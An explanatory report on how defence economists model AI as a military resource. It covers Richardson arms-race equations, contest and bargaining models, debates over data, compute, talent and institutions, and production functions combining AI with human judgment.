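# Modelling AI as a military resource in economic models of defence spending and arms competition

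## How do economists model military power and arms competition?

Defence economics studies how states divide resources between military and civilian uses, and how rivals respond to one another's arms. Economists in this field model military strength as the ability to win, deter or coerce, which a state produces from inputs such as soldiers, weapons, fuel, factories and know-how. Anything a state can turn into that ability is a military resource. Artificial intelligence (AI) has recently become one, since software now does some of the work of analysts, pilots, planners and engineers. Economists have begun to add AI to their models, most of which predate it.

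New weapons are a familiar subject in defence economics. Hartley's *Defence Economics* lists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean's *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960) among the field's pioneering texts. Hartley also describes how new technologies have repeatedly replaced old ones, usually with more expensive equipment, as when cannon ended the use of castles and tanks replaced cavalry. Before economists can analyse AI, they need a way to connect a state's spending with its military strength, and its strength with other states' choices.

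### Spending and security

Most models try to explain military spending, because governments publish figures for it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps one of the main databases. Its *Sources and methods* defines military spending to include pay, pensions, operations, procurement, military research and bases, but not civil defence or veterans' benefits. SIPRI describes the total as an input measure with no direct relation to military capability or security. Hartley notes that economists have traditionally dealt with this by assuming that output equals input. The assumption is convenient but rather weak, because one state may get far more from a billion dollars than another, and a technology that improves what a budget buys would not show up in the spending figures.

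How heavy a country's military spending looks also depends on whether economists measure it in dollars or as a share of national output, which is called the defence burden. In the figures for 2018 that Hartley gives, the United States spent $649 billion and Saudi Arabia $67.6 billion, but the defence burden was 3.2% for the United States and 8.8% for Saudi Arabia.

Economists can model military force much as they model steel, with a production function, which is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Unlike steel output, however, security is relative. When one country doubles its missiles, its neighbour becomes less safe, even if the missiles are purely for defence. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020), in *Arming in the global economy*, express the same idea in economic terms. Each state's arms harm its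 rival, but each state ignores that harm when deciding how much to arm, so both arm more than they would if they could decide together.

### Guns and butter

When a state buys arms, it gives up other uses of the same resources, which for Hartley means hospitals, schools, roads or lower taxes. In a guns-and-butter model, a state divides limited resources between arms and civilian goods. In the simplest version, the state has a fixed income, and each extra unit of guns means one less unit of butter.

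Governments can delay the trade-off between military and social spending by several years if they borrow, and a model with a single period will miss this delayed effect. The International Monetary Fund's *Defense Spending* (2026), a chapter of its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), covers up to 164 economies and finds that a defence build-up can lift economic activity in the short term, but can also push up prices, weaken public finances and crowd out social spending. According to Scroll.in, an Indian news site that reported the findings, governments borrow to pay for roughly two-thirds of build-ups, and public debt rises by about 7 percentage points within three years. When they cut other programmes instead, spending on health, education and social protection falls sharply. In wartime, debt rises by about 14 points, and social spending falls however the government finds the money.

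### Richardson's action and reaction

The oldest formal account of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, traces what later researchers made of them. For two identical states with arms levels x and y, the equations are:

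x′ = ky − ax + g

y′ = kx − ay + g

Here x′ is the rate at which the first state's arms grow. The coefficient k measures how strongly the state reacts to each unit of its rival's arms. The coefficient a measures what Richardson called fatigue, which is how much the state's existing arms slow further growth. The constant g represents grievance, a motive to arm that would exist even if the rival had no arms.

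The race is in equilibrium when both rates of change are zero. With x equal to y, the first equation then becomes (a − k)x = g, so each side ends up with x = g/(a − k). Whether the two states reach this point depends on k and a. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that any gap between the two sides shrinks at the rate a + k, so the arsenals of identical states always converge on each other. Adding the equations shows that the total settles only if a is greater than k. If reaction (k) outweighs fatigue (a), both arsenals grow exponentially. For states that differ, the race settles only if the product of the two fatigue coefficients exceeds the product of the two reaction coefficients.

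Suppose a = 0.5 and k = 0.4 per year, and g = 10. Each side's arms then settle at g/(a − k) = 10/0.1 = 100. If k rises to 0.45, the resting point doubles to 200, and at k = 0.5 there is no resting point. When k is just below a, a small change in how strongly states react to each other's arms has a very large effect on how much they arm.

Richardson models can also include delay. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) models each state as responding to past arms levels, because intelligence work, parliamentary debate and building factories take time. This delay alone can destabilise a race that would otherwise settle. For two identical states with a greater than k, the race is stable only if (a + k) times the delay is below π/2. With a = 0.5 and k = 0.4, the longest tolerable delay is about 21 months. Beyond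 that, small disturbances grow into swings because each side keeps correcting for a situation that has already passed. Faria and Martynyuk also correct an earlier result by another author, which put the threshold three times too high. They claim that peace is impossible past the threshold, but the mathematics does not support this because the model does not include a decision to go to war.

Richardson himself cautioned that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith also criticises their vagueness. The coefficient a could represent exhaustion, the speed at which a state moves towards a target, or bureaucratic inertia, and the equation would look the same each time. The empirical evidence is also weak. Richardson took the exponential growth of military budgets between 1908 and 1914 as support, but a military-industrial lobby inside each country could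 produce the same curve without the countries reacting to each other. According to Smith, most surveys find limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations in spending over time. India and Pakistan looked like the best case, with a fairly steady pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The model has lasted as a way of organising questions about arms races, but little evidence supports using it for forecasting.

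### The contest

Economists were bound to want a model in which states do stop to think. In the one they use most, each side chooses its effort to get the best result it can, given what the other side does. The link between effort and result is a contest success function, a formula that turns two sides' military efforts into each side's chance of winning or its share of the prize. From here on g and h are the efforts of the two sides, and g no longer means grievance. The ratio form of the contest is:

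p = Ag^m / (Ag^m + Bh^m)

Here p is the first side's chance of winning, and 1 − p is the second side's. A and B measure effectiveness, or how much each unit of effort counts. The exponent m is decisiveness, which sets how strongly a small edge in effort changes the outcome. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls m the mass effect. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, call it effectiveness, but this report uses that word only for A and B.

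Suppose A and B are equal and one side puts in twice the effort of the other. That side wins 59% of the time when m = 0.5, 67% when m = 1, and 89% when m = 3. As m grows without limit, the larger force always wins, which Hirshleifer points out is the assumption in Frederick Lanchester's equations of battle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, drawing on work by Hao Jia, also interpret m as the absence of noise, so m is higher when luck, weather and confusion matter less.

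Now let the prize be worth V and let each unit of effort cost 1. The first side wants to make Vp − g as large as possible. It should keep adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, so the first thing to work out is how fast p rises with g. The odds of winning, p/(1 − p), equal (A/B)(g/h)^m. A 1% increase in g therefore raises the odds by about m%, and in terms of the probability itself this means that p rises at the rate mp(1 − p)/g. Multiply by V, set the result equal to the cost of 1, and rearrange:

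g = mVp(1 − p)

The second side solves the same problem with p and 1 − p swapped. The swap doesn't change their product, so h = mVp(1 − p) as well. Both sides therefore spend the same amount, even when one is more effective than the other. These equal amounts cancel out of the contest formula, which leaves p = A/(A + B).

With V = 100, m = 1 and equal effectiveness, p is one half and each side spends 100 × ½ × ½ = 25, so together they spend half the value of the prize fighting over it. Each side expects to win 50, for a net gain of 25. A binding promise to disarm and share the prize would have given each side 50, but no such promise is available, because if neither side armed, either could take everything with a tiny force.

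The product p(1 − p) in the formula is largest when the odds are even, so spending in the model is heaviest between well-matched rivals. Spending also rises in proportion to m, but only up to a point. For two equal sides that point is m = 2, where each would spend 50 and gain nothing. Above that, a side would do better to drop out, so the equilibrium disappears. Garfinkel and Skaperdas often keep m at or below 1 for technical reasons like this.

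The contest also fits inside a guns-and-butter model. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, two identical states each start with resources R and divide them between guns and butter, and the winner takes all the butter. An extra gun raises a state's chance of winning but leaves less butter to win. These effects balance when each state puts m/(m + 1) of its resources into guns, which is half when m = 1. Two states with 100 each would then each spend 50 on guns and expect 50 of butter, whereas each could have had 100 if neither had armed.

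If one state in this model has 120 and the other has 80, with m = 1, each still buys 50 of guns. The defence burden is 42% for the richer state and 63% for the poorer one, yet both expect to end up with the same amount of butter. Hirshleifer named this the paradox of power. It happens because the poorer side has less to lose by fighting over the pool and more to gain. The result need not hold if the two states' products depend on each other, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn, or if one state is much better at making butter and so must give up more butter for each gun.

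These results depend a lot on the choice of formula. Hirshleifer compared the ratio form with one in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts. In the difference form, a side with no weapons keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize, because a victor has trouble finding and carrying off all the spoils. With a prize of 100 and a gentle enough curve, neither side arms and each keeps 50, whereas the ratio form with m = 1 gives total spending of 50 over the same prize. In another of his examples, one side valued the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spent about 66, and the second spent nothing but still kept about 7% of the prize. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suits an open battlefield with good information and weapons that keep working, while the difference form suits wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

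Data could help settle this, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions when they wrote in 2007. We can therefore use the numbers from these models to infer the direction of an effect under stated assumptions, but not to predict a budget.

### War as a failed bargain

A contest model can predict how much two states arm, but not whether they fight. To explain why states fight, most economists and political scientists start from *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995), which begins with the fact that war is costly. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and fighting costs each of them 10. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40. These splits, which here give each side between 40 and 60, make up the bargaining range, and its width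 equals the sum of the two sides' costs of war. Powell (2006) calls the question of why states ever fight when they could settle within this range the inefficiency puzzle of war. Fearon found essentially two answers that are consistent with rational leaders. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to exaggerate both, so they may misjudge what the other side will accept. The second is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself not to use power it will have later, so a deal that looks good today may be worthless next year.

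States that keep this kind of peace may still spend heavily on arms because, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress, weapons improve a state's bargaining position. Newer models combine contest functions with bargaining. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, places a contest function inside a negotiation between a government and rebels whose strength can change after the government has made its offer. Above a certain level of uncertainty, no offer can guarantee peace, even if the two sides expect to be equally strong. Her setting is a civil war, but the logic seems to apply to states with new weapons untested in battle.

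Fearon (2011) criticised the standard models of arms competition. States make no choices in Richardson's model, cannot use their weapons in prisoner's dilemma models (where each side does best to arm whatever the other does), and cannot accumulate arms over the years in other models. Fearon's own model allows all three. In it, two equal states either build up arms until neither could make an attack worthwhile by suddenly building more, or fight at the outset because reaching that level would cost too much. The peaceful build-up is more likely when military technology favours the defender.

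### Where AI could enter

Three more terms recur in writing about AI and defence. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. A dual-use good is a good or technology with both civilian and military uses. A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, such as electricity. It spreads slowly because its users have to make many other changes before they benefit.

None of the models above has a parameter for AI, so an economist has to decide which existing parameters it changes. The most obvious is effectiveness, A, since better software might let the same number of aircraft or staff officers achieve more, raising A for the side that has it. AI might also change decisiveness, m, which is the same for both sides, for instance if better sensors leave less to chance. Changes in A and m can push spending in opposite directions. AI might also change the cost of arms,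 which the derivation above fixed at 1 per unit of effort. Cheap autonomous drones would lower that cost, while scarce chips might raise it.

AI can enter a guns-and-butter model through civilian output. A more productive economy can afford more arms, has more worth taking, and gives up more civilian goods for each weapon it builds. AI can enter the bargaining account through the cost of war. If machines are lost in place of soldiers, leaders may expect to lose less by fighting, which narrows the bargaining range.

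The speed of change is harder to place in these models. In Richardson's model with delay, stability depends on the strength of the reactions multiplied by the lag. If AI made states react ten times as fast and cut their delays to a tenth, the condition for stability would be the same. Problems arise when the two change by different amounts, for example when a rival's software improves every few months but procurement still takes years. A fast shift in military strength also makes commitment problems worse, and it gives a side that expects to be weaker later a reason to consider attacking now, which is called preventive attack.

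## Which AI resources are said to make a state militarily strong?

An economist who wants to include AI in a production function for military force must first decide what the input is. AI doesn't come in countable units, as soldiers and shells do. A state can buy chips, hire engineers and collect data, but these add to its military strength only in combination. Strategists have mostly responded by listing resources, and they disagree about which ones matter and how soon.

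### Scharre's four battlegrounds

One well-known list comes from Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It has four resources: data, computing hardware, talent and institutions. Scharre published the list in a 2023 book and gave a conference of economists a short version in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024). He compares the four resources to oil, which became something states would fight over in the industrial revolution, when coal and steel became the main inputs to national power. Russia's size made it Europe's leading economic power at the start of that revolution, but Britain and Germany industrialised faster and had overtaken it by 1900.

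Data matter because machine learning systems learn from examples: image-recognition systems need millions of labelled pictures, and large language models need trillions of words. Some observers expect China to win on data because it has a huge population and about half of the world's billion surveillance cameras, but Scharre thinks they overrate this advantage. Companies collect data from their users wherever they live, and Facebook and YouTube each have more than 2 billion users, compared with 1.2 billion for China's WeChat. The Chinese government also restricts what private companies may do with personal data, and pictures of faces do not help train an AI fighter pilot. In his view both countries have plenty of data, and the advantage goes to whichever is better at turning raw records into training material or generating that material artificially. The driverless-car company Waymo, for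 example, has driven more than 10 million miles on real roads without a driver and 20 billion in simulation.

Scharre thinks hardware, by contrast, is underrated. When he spoke, the compute used to train the most advanced models was doubling about every six months, partly because chips were improving but mostly because companies were buying many more of them. Chips are also physical objects, so one state can keep them from another, as the United States and its allies already do with export controls on China. Only five countries control the supply of the most advanced chips. Taiwan and South Korea make them, and the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make the machines that chip factories need. Scharre compares access to these chips with access to enriched uranium, which divides states into haves and have-nots.

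China produces more of the world's top AI scientists than any other country, but many of them leave. Of the Chinese undergraduates who go on to an AI doctorate in the United States, 90% stay there afterwards.

Scharre uses "institutions" to mean the organisations that turn the other three resources into something a military can use. His example is a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build an AI fighter pilot. Heron Systems, a small and almost unknown company, beat the defence giant Lockheed Martin in the final, and its program then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 15–0 in a simulator. Heron had made 100 AI agents fly against each other, on servers in an office closet, until the winner had more than 30 years of simulated flying time. Scharre tells the story to show all four resources working together, but it also poses a problem for ranking competitors by the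 size of their resources, since Lockheed Martin was a vastly larger company.

Algorithms are a third technical ingredient of machine learning, alongside data and hardware, but Scharre leaves them off his list because researchers publish their breakthroughs online, which makes it hard for any state to keep a good algorithm to itself. Algorithms can therefore be very important without giving one state an advantage over another. In the basic contest model, the first side's chance of winning is A/(A + B), where A and B are the two sides' effectiveness. If a new algorithm doubles both A and B, that chance does not change.

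Scharre cites research suggesting that better algorithms double what developers can get from a given amount of compute every eight to nine months. That is about 1.4 doublings a year, compared with two for compute itself, so by his figures algorithms account for roughly 40% of the combined growth. Leaving algorithms out of the list of resources makes sense only as long as they spread quickly.

### A resource-based view of military performance

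The economist Daniel Gross, in *Comment on Scharre*, calls Scharre's argument a "resource-based view" of military performance, after a theory of business strategy that Birger Wernerfelt set out in *A Resource-Based View of the Firm* (1984). Wernerfelt analysed a firm through what it owned and could do, whereas strategists had usually focused on its products and markets. On this theory, a firm's lasting advantage comes mainly from its internal resources and capabilities, and a firm that already holds a valuable resource can make it costly for latecomers to catch up.

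The tests that usually go with the theory came later, and management scholars generally credit them to Jay Barney's work in 1991. A useful resource gives a lasting advantage only if it is scarce, hard for rivals to copy, and hard to replace with something else. Scharre's four resources do unequally well on these tests:

| Resource | Scarce? | Hard to copy? | Hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Mostly not, though records of real combat are rare | Web text is easy to gather; combat records take a war | Partly, because simulation can supply some of it |
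| Computing hardware | Yes, for the most advanced chips | Yes, because very few firms can make the chips or the machines behind them | Partly, because better algorithms need less of it |
| Talent | Yes, at the top | Training takes years, but rivals can recruit people much faster | Uncertain, as AI systems take over some research work |
| Institutions | Good ones are | Yes, because habits and working relationships are hard to reproduce | Probably |

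Hardware does best on the first two tests, which helps to explain why so much of the debate is about chips. Data do worst, and Gross adds that they are typically specific to one domain, so a lead in one kind helps little with another. Talented people can leave a country, which matters more for states than the table suggests. China bears much of the cost of educating its scientists, and many of them end up in the United States. Institutions may pass all three tests, but nobody has a good unit for measuring them, and an economist would need one to include them in a production function.

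We can use the tests to judge whether an advantage is likely to last, but not how large it is. A firm can look at its profits, but a state has no comparable measure before a war. *Introduction*, by Agrawal, Gans and colleagues, opens the volume from the same conference and lists as an open question how extra investment in each of the four resources changes military effectiveness and bargaining power. It also reports an objection from the political scientist Jon Lindsay that willingness to bear losses often decides conflicts as much as firepower does.

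Gross also objects, drawing on Michael Porter's *What Is Strategy?* (1996), that controlling resources is not enough. A good strategy must also make them work together, so that the whole is worth more than the parts. Armed forces often find this hard. The US Army's Future Combat Systems and the Coast Guard's Deepwater programme both tried to build a modern "system of systems", and Gross says both collapsed under their own complexity. Software has made the problem worse. An F-35 fighter has about 8 million lines of code, more than 50 times as many as the computer that guided the Apollo missions.

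Integration is difficult for imitators too. If a rival had an 80% chance of matching each of four resources, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 41% chance of matching all four. An integrated force may therefore keep its advantage even when a rival can copy any single part of it.

A lead in resources can nevertheless disappear quickly. Gross points out that Germany led in military technology at the start of the Second World War, but the United States led by the end. The war brought more public money than peacetime ever had, and a willingness to fund several approaches to the same problem at once. The results included radar and the atomic bomb. But the Americans were drawing on existing science, research talent and factories, and Gross concludes that states should build up Scharre's four resources before a crisis. His example also suggests that a ranking of states by their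 current military AI is a poor guide to who would be ahead after several years of war, although a short war would leave no time to catch up.

Gross expects the way wars are fought to change slowly without such a crisis. Earlier gains may come from dull work such as recruitment, predicting when equipment will need repair, and reviewing surveillance video. The US military already used an AI tool to route supplies and personnel in the 1991 Gulf War. The tool's supporters claimed that it saved as much as DARPA had spent on AI research over the previous 30 years.

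### AI as a general-purpose technology

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whereas much writing on military AI treats it as a weapon, like a nuclear bomb or an aircraft carrier. A general-purpose technology spreads slowly, has great scope for continual improvement, and has many different uses as well as many users (a screw has many users but only one use, fastening things). Electricity shows why the spread is slow. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work around that.

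Ding and Dafoe derive three claims about military effects from these features. First, the technology improves many military activities a little, and these improvements together matter more than any one weapon. Second, it raises the productivity of civilian industry, which can then produce more arms. Third, its largest effects come decades after the original invention. They add a fourth claim, the industrial dependency hypothesis, that the armed forces that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the new technology.

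The last claim contradicts two other political scientists, Michael Horowitz and Daniel Drezner, who suggested that a technology driven by private companies should spread quickly from leaders to laggards and so narrow military gaps. Ding and Dafoe reply that a military needs more than a dynamo to electrify. It also needs technicians, spare parts, training and new routines across hundreds of applications, and those come from the surrounding economy.

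To test this, they examine how armed forces adopted electricity between the late nineteenth century and the Second World War. Navies and armies used it for many purposes, including searchlights, telegraphs, telephones, radio and firing all of a ship's guns together from one trigger. Few people foresaw which uses would matter. Magazines predicted electric rays that would destroy armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor who did more than almost anyone to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", but by the First World War ships could hardly operate without it.

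Electricity also had a large indirect effect on industry. Electric motors supplied just under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when war broke out in 1914, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Ding and Dafoe attribute surges like this to cheap and plentiful electricity, though the war budget must also have contributed a great deal.

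Militaries were slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried radio by 1900, but the German air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938. Some of the obstacles were social. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers disliked a device that let people on shore give orders to a captain at sea.

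For the industrial dependency hypothesis, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists, tested equipment and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. In 1904 it became the first to jam enemy radio in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported critical components, and the war cut off those imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read their detailed marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners.

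Russia was poorer than Britain overall, so its failure might have had nothing to do with electricity in particular. Ding and Dafoe therefore also compare the two countries' submarines, which were new at about the same time but had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best were as good as foreign ones. The check is clever but imperfect, because submarines themselves ran partly on electricity. Russia also depended on Germany for their diesel-electric engines, and suffered for it when the war began. The British–Russian comparison is a single case, and Ding and Dafoe accept that this limits how far the result generalises.

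If AI followed electricity's timetable from a start in the early 2010s, the slow phase could last until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe note that general-purpose technologies may be taking less time to bring benefits, and events since 2021 support that. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and International Security*, a study from the AI company OpenAI, that roughly one person in ten worldwide now uses large AI models, which barely existed as consumer products four years earlier. Civilian use of AI now looks unlikely to lag as long as electricity's did.

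Militaries may still be slow to use AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends much more on how well the military assimilates it than on the technology itself. Scharre saw signs of slow adoption in Ukraine in 2024. A drone developer showed him a system that could guide a drone to its target after the pilot let go of the controls, but it only locked onto a patch of pixels and kept it centred. The image classifiers that armies were starting to use were by then more than ten years old.

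An economist would model the two views differently. In Scharre's account, more chips and better engineers raise a state's military effectiveness fairly directly. In Ding and Dafoe's account, much of the gain comes late and through civilian output, so a measure of today's military AI programmes would miss most of it. Ding and Dafoe also disagree with the common focus on elite researchers, arguing that a state has more need of a wide base of ordinary AI engineers to adapt general models to hundreds of military tasks.

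### Is compute the new oil?

Some analysts think compute matters more than any other AI resource. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares it with oil and steel capacity because it is useful, concentrated, controllable and scarce. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Nvidia has an estimated 80–95% of the market for AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and TSMC depends on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Oil production was never that concentrated, even in the Second World War, when oil shortages badly hampered Germany and Japan. As for scarcity, a top Nvidia chip costs three times as much as its equivalent did five years ago, after adjusting for inflation.

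Better algorithms can reduce the need for chips. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's GPT-4 from the year before at about a tenth of the training cost. IAPS argues that demand for chips keeps growing anyway, because developers who find a more efficient method train larger models and serve more users. Spending on compute has risen for a decade while algorithms improved. This shows that compute remains valuable to those who have it, but a state with less of it can still reach last year's level cheaply. Whether that level is good enough depends on the military task, and some tasks, such as the pixel tracking done by the drone in Ukraine, need almost no compute.

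Chips also differ from oil in how an embargo affects a state. An oil embargo can stop an army within months because fuel is used up when it is burned. Chips last for years, so a state that loses access to new ones can keep using its existing data centres, though its computing capacity grows more slowly. Stockpiled chips also lose value faster than stockpiled oil, because the computing performance that a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

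Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a state with ten times its adversary's AI compute could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. They estimate that the United States has more than five million dedicated AI chips, which could produce in a single day several times the text of all books ever written. But they say nobody has found a way to use that much output to change the foundations of national power, either because the models are not yet capable enough or because users have not found the right methods.

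They propose two measures that governments could track in the meantime. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce useful AI output, such as words of text, at a given level of quality. (Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it.) Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use the country's compute for a national purpose and that capacity becoming available. A country might have an enormous number of chips spread among private companies and still be slow to direct them at a military problem.

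Suppose country X can produce 10 units of AI output a month but needs 12 months to mobilise, while country Y can produce 2 units a month and needs one month to mobilise. After six months, Y has produced 10 units for its armed forces and X has produced none. X's total overtakes Y's after about 15 months. A ranking by total compute puts X far ahead, which is correct for a long rivalry but not for a short war. These numbers are invented, and Pruet and colleagues do not estimate either measure for any country.

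More compute might also bring no benefit until it crosses some threshold. Pruet and colleagues give military planning as an example. A change of supply routes might look attractive for the next five decisions but turn out badly at the sixth. A planning system that looks five decisions ahead will choose the change, while one that looks eight ahead can detect the problem and set similar traps for its opponent. A smooth production function would poorly predict an advantage that increases in jumps like this.

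In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) try to map the inputs that compute itself depends on. Their model is a cause-and-effect diagram in the style of system dynamics, a method for studying feedback and delay. It starts with a cabinet of servers and builds up to a data centre and then to a nation. They assume that a nation's AI power depends on its total computing speed, measured in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ operations per second). At the speed they give for Nvidia's H100 chip, one zettaFLOPS takes about 250,000 chips.

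In the model, growth in AI creates shortages of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, and a state responds by investing in whatever is short. Each investment takes effect after a different delay, so a state that secures chips quickly may be unable to power or cool them. If it doesn't fix the shortage, demand falls and growth stalls. Clancy and Naugle therefore expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, which foreign resources can extend for a while. The model also includes a rival, which can try to worsen any of these shortages.

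They also suggest a measure of AI sovereignty, meaning how far a state controls its own AI. One part is the share of its total compute that the state controls itself, and the other is the equivalent share of its advanced models. For example, a state with 50 zettaFLOPS that rents 10 of them from abroad would score 0.8 on compute. Control matters in wartime because a foreign supplier could withdraw its services.

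Even compute at home may not be safe, because data centres are large and hard to hide. On 1 March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Ranking states by compute alone ignores how much of it would survive a war. Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned their diagram into a simulation, so it can't be used to predict which shortage would limit a state first or how much power the state would lose. The diagram also leaves out improvements in training efficiency, which have recently become important.

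### When algorithms outrun compute

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote about how AI companies might agree to pace their progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he states that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable anywhere, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, similarly wrote in a post that better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute or less. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 covered the post in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

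At top speed, one zettaFLOPS of chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 28 hours. Chips run well below top speed in real training, but the comparison still suggests that the final training run accounts for only a small part of a large compute stock's use.

Kaplan does not conclude that compute has stopped mattering. He calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find the better algorithms in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how this works. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to try them, and compute runs the tests. One formula he uses, which comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes progress in software proportional to:

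(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here can be human or AI. Ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times the compute with the same labour makes it about 2.8 times as fast. A state or company needs ten times as much of both to progress ten times as fast. The outside evaluator METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent research acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute a company would buy for its more productive researchers.

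This weakens Scharre's case for leaving algorithms off the list. If better algorithms come partly from large experiments, a state with more compute can expect to find more of them, and it can keep them to itself for longer if its companies stop publishing. Kaplan says AI companies rarely share even the curves that show how well their models learn, which is very different from the open research community Scharre described.

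At Scharre's rate of improvement, algorithms become about seven times as efficient in two years. A state with ten times its rival's compute but algorithms two years older would then have only about 1.4 times its rival's effective training compute. National Inference Compute partly accounts for this because it counts output at a given quality, but a total in zettaFLOPS would still show the state ten times ahead.

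## How does AI combine with people, equipment and organisation?

Effective compute is an input, and how much an army gains from more of it depends on what else the army has. Software that finds enemy vehicles in drone footage is of little use if nobody can act on the finding in time. A production function for military force can represent this if it has more than one input.

In the simplest version, force F comes from the amount of AI a state uses, A, and from its human judgment and organisation, H. (A stood for effectiveness in the contest formula, but from here on it stands for AI.) Economists often combine two inputs like this:

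F = (0.5A^r + 0.5H^r)^(1/r)

The number r, which cannot exceed 1, determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% fall in the price of AI relative to people leads an army that minimises its costs to raise its ratio of AI to people by about 2%. When the elasticity is above 1, an input's share of the budget rises as it becomes relatively cheaper, and economists usually call the inputs substitutes. When it is below 1, that share falls, and they call the inputs complements. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies a function of this kind to civilian work and treats an elasticity of 0.5 as strong complementarity.

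Gross sorts the military uses of AI in a similar way. AI complements skilled people when it automates routine tasks, such as identifying targets, because they can then concentrate on the unusual cases. It substitutes for people when it undertakes complex tasks, such as coordinating huge numbers of expendable drones. Routine work is also the easiest to take away from people, so the analyst who used to label the images loses that work, but the officer who relies on the labels can do more. The elasticity therefore depends on whom H includes.

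How much labour AI can replace also depends on the task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) measures this for sorting items into categories, which is roughly what target identification involves. With two categories, a small AI set-up replaced 80% of the human labour and a medium one 91%. With 500 categories, 1% more training steps raised the share of labour replaced by about 0.5% at small scale, but by only 0.1% at medium scale. By analogy, software that only has to tell tanks from trucks could replace most of an analyst's work long before software that must name every type of vehicle.

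### A tenfold increase in AI

Suppose A and H both start at 1, so F is also 1. The state then raises A to 10 and leaves H at 1.

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to F = 2AH/(A + H). Force rises to 20/11, or 1.82. It stays below 2 however much AI is added, because H is 1 and A/(A + H) is always less than 1. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and force rises to (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)² = 4.33. With perfect substitution, r is 1 and force is the plain average of 10 and 1, which is 5.5.

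| Elasticity | Force when A = 10 | Gain from one more unit of A | Gain from one more unit of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.015 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Perfect substitution | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns show how the army should spend its next unit of money. With an elasticity of 0.5, another unit of judgment and organisation adds 100 times as much force as one of AI, so the money should go to people unless a unit of AI costs less than a hundredth as much. With an elasticity of 2, AI is the better purchase once a unit costs less than about a third as much as a unit of judgment and organisation. With perfect substitution, the army should buy whichever is cheaper and has no reason to keep both.

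Prices also affect how a budget should be divided between AI and people. If the two cost the same at first, the best budget gives half to each. If AI then becomes ten times cheaper, its best share falls to 24% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but rises to 91% with an elasticity of 2. An army that spends a shrinking share of its budget on AI may therefore be neglecting the technology or spending sensibly.

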